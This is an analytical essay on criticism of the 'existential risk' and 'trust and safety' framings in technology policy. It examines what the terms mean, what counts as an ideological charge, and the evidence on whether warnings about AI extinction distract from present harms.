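# The "Existential Risk" and "Trust and Safety" Framings as Targets of Criticism in Technology Policy

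## What the disputed terms mean, and what it means to call them ideological

"Existential risk" and "trust and safety" name two kinds of work on the dangers of technology. People who work on existential risk study dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). People who work in trust and safety write and enforce the rules of online platforms, where they deal with fraud, abuse and harmful content. The two fields developed separately and still have mostly different members, but writers on the left and the right accuse both of presenting ideology as neutral expertise. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put both terms on a list of enemies.

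How fair the accusation is depends on what the disputed terms and "ideological" mean. People on every side use these words loosely, which causes much of the quarrel.

### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" in its present meaning dates from *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is global and terminal. It would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or do lasting and "drastic" damage to what that life could become.

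This definition depends mainly on whether the damage is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. A catastrophe that kills nobody can still be existential if humanity could never recover from it.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition. An existential risk now meant a danger that could end intelligent life from Earth too early, or could drastically and for ever destroy its potential for "desirable future development". Besides extinction, he listed three ways humanity could fail. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest possible levels of economic productivity and control over nature. In flawed realisation, it reaches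 maturity, but in a dismal and irreparable form. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

Stagnation includes what Bostrom called plateauing, where progress levels off. So a peaceful world whose technology stayed forever a little above today's level would count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would not call it one. Classifying it that way requires someone to decide what "desirable" means. Bostrom wrote that the seriousness of a risk depends on an evaluation, and he stated the one he used: lives usually have positive value, their value adds up, and it does not depend on when they are lived.

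If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could live lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing those lives by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or 100 million. Bostrom therefore proposed "maxipok" as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never existing will reject this calculation, but can still want to prevent extinction for the sake of everyone now alive.

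Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined the idea more plainly for general readers. An existential risk is one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Ord named three ways to lose that potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form that nobody can change. The exact definition remains unsettled even among specialists. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and discusses, among other things, whether to measure the loss in expected value or in potential.

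Little of this has reached public debate. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is the form of existential risk people grasp most easily, and it has crowded out the others. Bostrom remarked as early as 2013 that most discussion covered only extinction. The word "existential" is partly to blame because it suggests a threat to existence but not a stunted future, according to *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good).

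Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both sides used terms loosely. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere and has criticised the focus on existential risk, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who takes the risk seriously, did the same with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat". Swoboda and colleagues used "existential" for extinction only. This matches how people talk, but it excludes the collapse and dystopia cases that the philosophers had deliberately included.

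"Catastrophic" describes how much harm an event would do, "existential" whether humanity could recover from it, and "long-term" when it would happen. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic without being existential. If an AI system permanently escaped human control next year, that would be existential but not long-term. Critics who set "existential" against "immediate" are therefore comparing permanence with timing. Defenders make a similar mistake when they treat every very large harm as a threat to the species.

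### From philosophy to a single sentence

Concern about existential risk is older than the term. Ord writes that philosophers discussed it during the Cold War under the heading of nuclear ethics, and that the conversation faded when the Cold War ended. Bostrom quotes a 1984 thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only total extinction cuts off all the history still to come.

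When Bostrom revived the subject of existential risk in 2002, he treated AI as one danger among many. He ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, very roughly by probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI the central concern.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be "a global priority", next to "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it hard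 to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI does not use the word "existential". *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), published the same day, opened by reporting a warning of "an existential threat to humanity". The organisers also stretched the statement, which places extinction from AI beside nuclear war as a priority, by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in their headline, which is a claim about size.

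### Trust and safety

The term "trust and safety" has no founding paper. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) traces its use in the technology industry back to at least 1999, with the auction site eBay among the early adopters. Buyers on eBay paid strangers for goods they had not seen, and "trust" at first meant confidence that the goods would arrive.

American law left companies to work out most of the rest. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) lets platforms host users' posts largely without liability, but does not specify how to run the service. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) did require formal procedures for copyright complaints. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, summarises a history by the law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman, in which companies made rules piecemeal, watched what competitors did, and responded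 to pressure from users, advertisers, journalists and politicians. Citron and Waldman think corporate self-interest shaped these practices, which did not necessarily serve the public.

As social media grew, the teams grew too, and their work eventually became a profession. Practitioners founded the Trust & Safety Professional Association in 2020 and held its first conference, TrustCon, in 2022. The association estimates that more than 100,000 people work in the field worldwide. Meta alone reports 40,000 in "safety and security", a broader category. The boom was short. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and immediately laid off half its workforce, including nearly a third of the trust-and-safety team, and other large companies also made cuts.

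Much of the daily work has nothing to do with political speech. Staff look for fake accounts, stolen payment cards, phishing links and bulk spam. They remove images of child sexual abuse, which American law requires platforms to report once they know of them. They also deal with stalking, threats and posts by people who may be about to kill themselves. Some employees write policy, while others build detection software, do research or handle legal compliance. Software flags a lot of material automatically, with support from human moderators, many of whom work for outsourcing firms in lower-wage countries. According to Blackwell, a typical moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each decision, and applies complicated rules that often change. Penalties range from removing a post to closing an account.

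Trust and safety work includes content moderation, which means deciding which posts and accounts to remove, limit, label or leave up. Only part of content moderation deals with disputed speech, but hate speech, election rumours and medical claims attract nearly all the controversy. Critics who call trust and safety censorship presumably don't object to phishing filters, and they ought to specify which part they mean. Similarly, a company can't defend a doubtful decision about a political post by pointing to its work against child abuse.

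"Responsible technology", which often appears beside these terms, covers tech ethics, responsible innovation and responsible AI, all efforts to build social and ethical checks into products. Trust-and-safety staff mostly deal with what users do to one another on a finished service, while a responsible-technology team tries to change the product earlier, for instance by checking before release whether a hiring program gives women lower scores. Companies use the phrase for anything from a published list of principles to a team with the power to delay a launch, so a criticism of one company's version may not apply to another's.

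### Framing

All these phrases are also frames. To frame an issue is to present it so that some causes, dangers and remedies stand out and others recede. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses interviews and large collections of newspaper articles and tweets to study how people make sense of AI. It gives an example of framing from the recycling industry. In the decades after the Second World War, the accepted phrase was "resource recovery", which covered both recycling and burning rubbish and hid the advantages of recycling. Supporters of recycling got people to say "resource recovery and recycling" instead. The advantages became easier to see, and the industry expanded rapidly.

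This happened even though both phrases were accurate. Rival groups promoted them in what sociologists call a framing contest. "Trust and safety" similarly presents the removal of a post as protection, while "content moderation" makes it sound like administration and "censorship" makes it sound like an abuse of power. Any term would frame its subject, so pointing out that a particular term does so is not yet a criticism.

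### Three ways to be ideological

Calling a frame ideological goes further. The French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined "ideology" during the Revolution to name a science of ideas. Eagleton (1994) recounts in *Ideology* that Napoleon turned the word into an insult for de Tracy and his circle, whom he called dreamers and windbags. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberals, conservatives and Marxists have all since developed critical uses of the word, so it is unsurprising that both left and right apply it to the technology industry.

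The most useful guide to what "ideological" can mean as an insult is a chapter by the philosopher Raymond Geuss, reprinted in Eagleton's collection. Geuss first sets aside a purely descriptive sense, in which any human group's beliefs, concepts and attitudes make up its ideology. In that sense AI researchers, moderators and their critics all have one. The pejorative sense is what matters for the dispute, and Geuss distinguishes three kinds of fault it can refer to: epistemic, functional and genetic.

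An epistemic charge is that a belief is false, unsupported by the evidence, or mistaken for a different kind of belief. Several of Geuss's versions of this charge are familiar from arguments about technology. People may present a value judgement as a statement of fact, which is the core of the complaint about "neutral expertise". They may treat something humans are doing as a natural process outside human control, as when companies describe ever stronger AI as inevitable. They may mistake one group's interest for everyone's. Or they may overlook that acting on a belief is making it true. For example, a government convinced that its rivals are racing to build AI can start that race by trying to keep up. Supporting an epistemic charge requires ordinary evidence, which means data and arguments about the claim and a close reading of what is presented as fact.

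A functional charge is that a belief has the effect of propping up an unjust arrangement of power. A belief can do this without justifying the arrangement. Geuss's example is the belief that a ruling class is strong and ruthless, which keeps people obedient without making them think the rulers are legitimate. A belief can also do this by drawing attention away from a conflict, in which case, Geuss notes, it need not contain any falsehood. The critic has to show that the effect occurred, that the belief helped cause it, and that the arrangement is unjust, since there is nothing wrong with supporting a legitimate exercise of power. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, describe a stronger functionalist view, on which the ideology exists *because* it supports an unjust order. A critic who takes this view also needs evidence of a mechanism, such as money flowing to people who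 spread the idea.

None of this bears directly on truth. Insurers profit from the belief that houses burn down, and houses do burn down.

A genetic charge concerns where a belief came from or why people hold it. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument about "TESCREAL", their acronym for seven movements that they regard as one bundle behind AI research, is largely genetic. It relies on evidence about who said what first, who paid, and what else they believed. Concluding that a belief is false because it has a bad origin is known as the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes a politician who supports a position on gun control only because her voters demand it. Her motive is not evidence for or against the position. Similarly, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy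 removes a reason to hold it without providing a reason to deny it. To infer that a belief is false, the critic would have to show that its source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare.

Geuss similarly holds that a belief's unsavoury history is a good reason for suspicion and extra care, but not in itself a ground for rejecting it. He allows one possible exception, for a belief that people hold only from motives they could not admit to themselves without seeing that they had no reason to hold it. He leaves open whether such cases exist.

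Klement also points out that a belief's origins can legitimately count *in favour* of it. If someone with good eyesight saw the cat on the mat in daylight, the cat is probably on the mat. People accept expert testimony for much the same reason. If a claim's only support is the authority of whoever makes it, an attack on that authority does remove the support.

### Securitisation

One functional effect, securitisation, has its own theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they kept the traditional view that security is about survival, but studied how people turn military, environmental, economic, societal or political issues into matters of survival. Somebody presents a problem as an existential threat to something valued and so wins support for "emergency measures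 beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*.

Speaking in this way is an act, like making a promise or naming a ship, and it succeeds only if it convinces an audience. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of the migrant camp at Calais. Calling it "the Jungle" portrayed it as lawless, which prepares listeners to accept measures meant for a lawless place.

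"Existential" has a broader meaning here than in Bostrom's work. The threat can be to a state, an economy or a national identity, even if humanity is in no danger. The theory also doesn't cover whether a threat is real. An astronomer who reported an incoming asteroid would also be securitising it, and would be right to do so. The theory is about power, specifically which rules people set aside and on whose word.

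### Two cases

The 2023 extinction statement contains the word "should", so it is clearly more than a report of fact. But it also presupposes a risk large enough to rank with pandemics and nuclear war, and it gives no probability or argument for that risk. An epistemic critic therefore has to find the arguments elsewhere and show that they fail. Bostrom conceded in 2013 that no rigorous method yields precise probabilities for such scenarios, but argued that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. That seems right, though it does not show that the risk is high. The critic can also make the narrower point that, although the organisers' headline began "Top AI Scientists Warn", knowing how neural networks work does not qualify anyone to rank the world's priorities.

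To show that the warning was ideological in the functional sense, a critic would need evidence from bills, lobbying records or budgets that it strengthened a few AI companies, and a reason to think the gain unjust. A rise in investment after May 2023 would not be enough, because it might have happened anyway. As for securitisation, the signatories asked for "a global priority", which is less than a suspension of the rules. Their comparisons bring emergency powers to mind, but whether anyone obtained such powers depends on what governments did next.

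The genetic charge is stronger than usual here, because the statement is a single sentence with no argument and readers have only the signatures to go on. They can reasonably give less weight to the signatures of executives who sell AI, but that reason does not obviously apply to Hinton, who had announced that month that he was leaving Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. The organisers also noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, so a stake in the AI business cannot by itself explain who did. Even if none of the signatures were good evidence of the danger, that would not change how large the danger is.

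Suppose a platform removes a post urging parents to refuse a vaccine and tells the user it did so "for safety". The platform is making two factual claims, that the post broke a rule and that leaving it up would probably have led to harm. Relevant evidence includes the wording of the rule, the medical literature, research on whether such posts change behaviour, and the rate at which appeals succeed. Calling the removal a matter of safety also involves a judgement about how much restriction of speech the risk justifies. Hardly anyone notices that judgement when a platform removes a phishing link, but it may be the whole dispute over the vaccine post.

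A functional critic would claim that removals like this one protect a party, a government or an industry. To show this, the critic would have to compare how the platform treats similar posts from different sides. A raw count of removals would not be enough, because one side may break the rules more often.

Under the genetic charge, evidence about origins can do more damage to trust and safety, which consists largely of decisions, than to existential risk, which is primarily a claim about the world. Suppose the critic finds an e-mail in which an official demanded the post's removal. The e-mail does not make the post accurate or harmless. But a removal is an act as well as a claim, and an act's origin can make it wrong. If the official threatened the company, the post's author may have a constitutional complaint in the United States even if the post was nonsense. The genetic fallacy is a mistake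 about truth, so a platform cannot cite it to excuse a decision made under coercion.

### "Doomer" and "censorship"

The critics' terms are also frames. Buchanan and Levinson ask how people who expose a society's ideology, and who usually live in that society, can know that their own claims are free of distortion. They see some hope in cases such as the first British abolitionists, who reached sound moral conclusions while surrounded by racist ideology. This shows that criticism from inside a society is possible, but critics' claims are still subject to the tests.

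"Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who warns that AI could cause catastrophe. It makes a genetic charge by implying that the person warns out of temperament and has no reasons worth hearing. It also lumps together people who put the chance of disaster at 5% and people who put it at 95%. To justify the label on epistemic grounds, its users would have to answer those people's arguments. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts on AI and finds that Andreessen, in his, recasts worries about inequality, ethics and precaution as ideological or irrational, and dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". Treating caution as a character defect is convenient for AI investors such as Andreessen, but by the standard that protects the 2023 signatories, that convenience does not show that he is wrong.

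"Censorship" has a different weakness in that it has two meanings. In the narrow sense, a state suppresses speech, so a critic needs evidence that officials were behind a removal. In the broad sense, anyone with power over a channel removes something from it. The charge is then true of every platform, and even of spam filters, but the word still carries the disgrace of the narrow sense. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, argues that right-wing accusations of bias and censorship had little evidence behind them but still worked, because companies retreated from moderation after years of lawsuits, congressional inquiries and threats. Jackson is hardly a detached observer, having been an analyst for the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021. If he is right about how well the accusation worked, that is a finding about its function, not about whether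 officials pressured platforms or how hard. Only the record of what officials wrote and did can show that.

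## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the existential risk framing most often complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. In Geuss's terms, this "distraction argument" is a functional charge, so the critic has to show that talk of extinction reduced the attention given to present harms.

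The argument took shape in spring 2023. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained of science fiction "dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's existing harms for years. The criticism got sharper after the Center for AI Safety released its statement two weeks later. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called talk of extinction a "ghost story" that served to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation has to solve. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Timnit Gebru, at a human rights conference in June, described it as a diversion by the same people who were investing in AI companies.

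The same month, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its editors thought that portraying AI as all-powerful pushed countries into a race, attracted investors, weakened the case for regulation and let a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They compared the effect to "a magician's sleight of hand", a phrase Price (2024) quotes with some indignation in *Big bang, low bar*.

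Not everyone who makes this argument dismisses long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say they take these risks seriously. They object to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets while capable systems already in use need governing, and to treating speculative disasters as if anyone could calculate their probability.

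The newest version of the charge dates from September 2026, after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that whatever these men believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The timing gives more reason to suspect that the executives wanted to distract people than to believe that they succeeded. Executives had been issuing such warnings since 2023, and by Lennard's own account the opposition grew anyway. It might have grown faster without the warnings, but that claim needs evidence.

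### The argument in premises

Most of these statements take up a few sentences in an interview or an opinion piece. Swoboda and colleagues tried to write the argument out in full. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- hype about AI and investment in it increase;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer the discussion towards future risks;
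- political leaders aim their bills at possible future developments in AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the question is whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

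Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does, since its release made people both want to invest in AI and worry about it. They add that the extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. This last point seems weak, because very little of the money invested in AI companies is meant for auditing them.

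Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent, but note that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the 2023 statement. Executives have long had influence in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they used it to play risks down. On this view, arguing for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but firms do that with or without talk of extinction, and such talk if anything strengthens the case for regulating them. The comparison with tobacco doesn't quite meet the critics' point, though, because they are suspicious of AI executives for playing the danger up.

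The evidence on corporate framing is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Pichai's statement about one embarrassing product does not show what Google usually tells legislators. The OpenAI complaint is stronger evidence, since a company that wanted everyone to worry about future AI would have little reason to silence employees who did.

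Their main example on legislation is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI likewise dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The California example is now dated, but later events there support their case. In 2025 the state passed a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models and, in the same session, one on companion chatbots, a present-day concern.

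Swoboda and colleagues reject the bridging premise because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They concede that there could be some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that a waste of effort. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check their choice of examples, but it doesn't refute their argument. Critics have interests too; Nick Clegg made much the same distraction argument while he was Meta's president of global affairs.

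A bigger problem is that the reconstruction leaves out the simplest way distraction could happen, which could occur even if all four effects on the list were imaginary. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Their argument doesn't depend on hype or scheming executives. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a field can drift towards one topic without anyone intending it.

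### What people worry about

"Distraction" can mean that individuals stop caring about present harms, that institutions stop working on them, or that money goes elsewhere. The best evidence by far is about individuals.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their 69 hypotheses in advance.

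Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

The main test uses three ratings. "Capability" asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. After the first study Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. So in the second they asked separately about "likelihood", meaning the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact", meaning how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three. These are the effects of reading the existential-risk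 headlines, in points on each scale:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
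| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

As intended, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't make people think it was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first study they made people think it was more capable of doing so. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were much more likely.

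One result does look like distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The p-value, adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, is 0.051, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. This kind of correction protects against false alarms but also makes a real effect harder to detect, so the narrow miss is not a good reason to dismiss the result. A better reason is that it did not replicate in the third study. The estimated effect there was +0.11, and the coefficient and p-value together imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which is inconsistent with a fall anywhere near 0.42.

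Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, which is about right, but the title of their article makes a stronger claim.

The experiment also has limits. Its rating scales let people give high marks to everything, whereas an editor with one free slot on the front page has to choose. If a story about extinction displaces one about biased hiring software, the reader never learns about the software, and comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing can't detect that loss. The participants had also lived through a year of extinction headlines before the first study began, so even the control group had already been exposed to them. None of the participants were taking part as newspaper editors, grant officers or committee chairs. The results show that a handful of headlines doesn't reduce an ordinary person's concern about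 present harms in the short run, but they don't show what several years of such headlines did to newsrooms, funders, research agendas or legislatures.

Longer exposure can change people's views on extinction more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if development went on unimpeded, was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. People who choose to attend such an event don't represent the general public, and the reported changes all concern existential risk, so they don't show whether anyone came to care less about bias.

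### What institutions work on and pay for

There is no evidence as strong as an experiment on whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues rest part of their case on a 2023 analysis from an online forum, whose author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the existential-risk camp. The analysis draws on new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Its author called each kind of evidence weak on its own, which seems fair.

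The policy strand is the most useful, partly because it includes evidence on both sides. Biden's executive order addressed both kinds of concern. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction or catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept this reason and compare the event to a climate summit that leaves out local air pollution. This is a reasonable defence of one summit, but it would be less reassuring if the organisers of every summit used it.

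Search interest in most present harms, and in the researchers and organisations working on them, held steady or grew after extinction reached the news in spring 2023. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. There was no clear effect for most topics. These estimates rely on the assumption that no unmeasured factor drives both kinds of search, which the analyst conceded is false.

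Several prominent critics of the extinction warnings, including Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster during this period. This could mean that concern about one AI risk increases concern about others. It could equally mean that a public dispute draws attention to the people involved, which doesn't in itself help someone who was refused a loan by a faulty program.

AI researchers don't seem to have made extinction their main concern either. In the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their greatest worry. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) all ranked higher. However, researchers' worries are only loosely connected to what they can get funding to study.

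Crowding out seems most likely in funding, because a grant can only be spent once. Müller and Spielkamp note that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This funding is a loss to work on present harms only if it would otherwise have gone there. Much of it comes from donors who were drawn to AI by existential risk, and without that concern they might well have funded pandemic preparedness or malaria nets.

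In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations continued to make large grants to groups working on present harms, including Gebru's institute. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work but did not say over how many years. Grants take months to arrange, so the 2023 figures could not have shown a slow change in what funders favored.

Müller and Spielkamp argue more convincingly that long-term existential risk takes up a substantial share of the funding within alignment research, so that problems like chatbots manipulating their users' emotions can go neglected. These projects do compete for the same grants and the same few specialists. Testing the claim would require sorting the grants by topic and year to see whether the share for present-day problems fell as total funding grew. Even if it did, a smaller share of a much larger total could mean more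 money for both kinds of work.

### Extinction as a campaign message

Talk of extinction is a very poor way to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 on which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces respondents to make trade-offs that ordinary rating scales let them avoid.

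Jobs ranked first, and children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It ranked highest among 18- to 24-year-olds, who placed it fourth out of six.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, and they believe the catastrophic risks are real. One would therefore not expect them to seek this result. However, the method ranks messages against one another, so the bottom theme could still move a fair number of people. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one badly received line about an AI therapist was enough to drag down the whole mental health theme.

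Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. Their data also make the first reason look doubtful, since messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than those about extinction. This may be because people find a bomb easier to picture than extinction.

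A later experiment had a similar result. The protest research group Social Change Lab had set out its plans in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal to test how different AI harms affect people's intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition. The trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14.

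People are much less likely to name AI as a threat unprompted than to say it concerns them when asked directly. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) estimates that 9% of British adults would mention AI if asked, without prompting, to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. Yet when pollsters ask directly about losing control of AI, around 60% say they are concerned, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025 found similar levels of concern about AI's effect on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%), but AI itself ranked low on people's lists of important problems, behind war, climate change and unemployment. So many people will agree that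 AI might get out of control without thinking about it much, and asking only whether they are worried doesn't show whether they consider it a priority.

Search data are consistent with this. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement of May 2023 but remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose as the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Two years of extinction warnings had not stopped the public from noticing a shocking case of present harm.

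This counts against the claim that extinction talk has captured the public, but it counts less against the claim about institutions. As Trippenbach and colleagues point out, elites and organised interests largely decide what happens when the public doesn't care much about an issue. Ministers and funders could be absorbed in extinction because few voters are watching. Campaigners may also have hurt their own cause if they spent years leading with extinction, a weak message, when they could have been talking about jobs and children.

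### Complements or rivals

The usual reply to the distraction argument is that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. Brauner and Chan (2023), two doctoral students working on AI safety, made this reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* a few weeks after the *Nature* editorial. The article's standfirst went further, suggesting that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, also asks why people shouldn't care about both. He thinks that limited time and money are a reason to combine the two kinds of work, since separate camps would duplicate effort, and that decisions about AI now may limit later choices.

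Trippenbach and colleagues make this reply concrete. They argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, clear liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with those powers could also use them against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that politicians might instead settle for age limits on chatbots.

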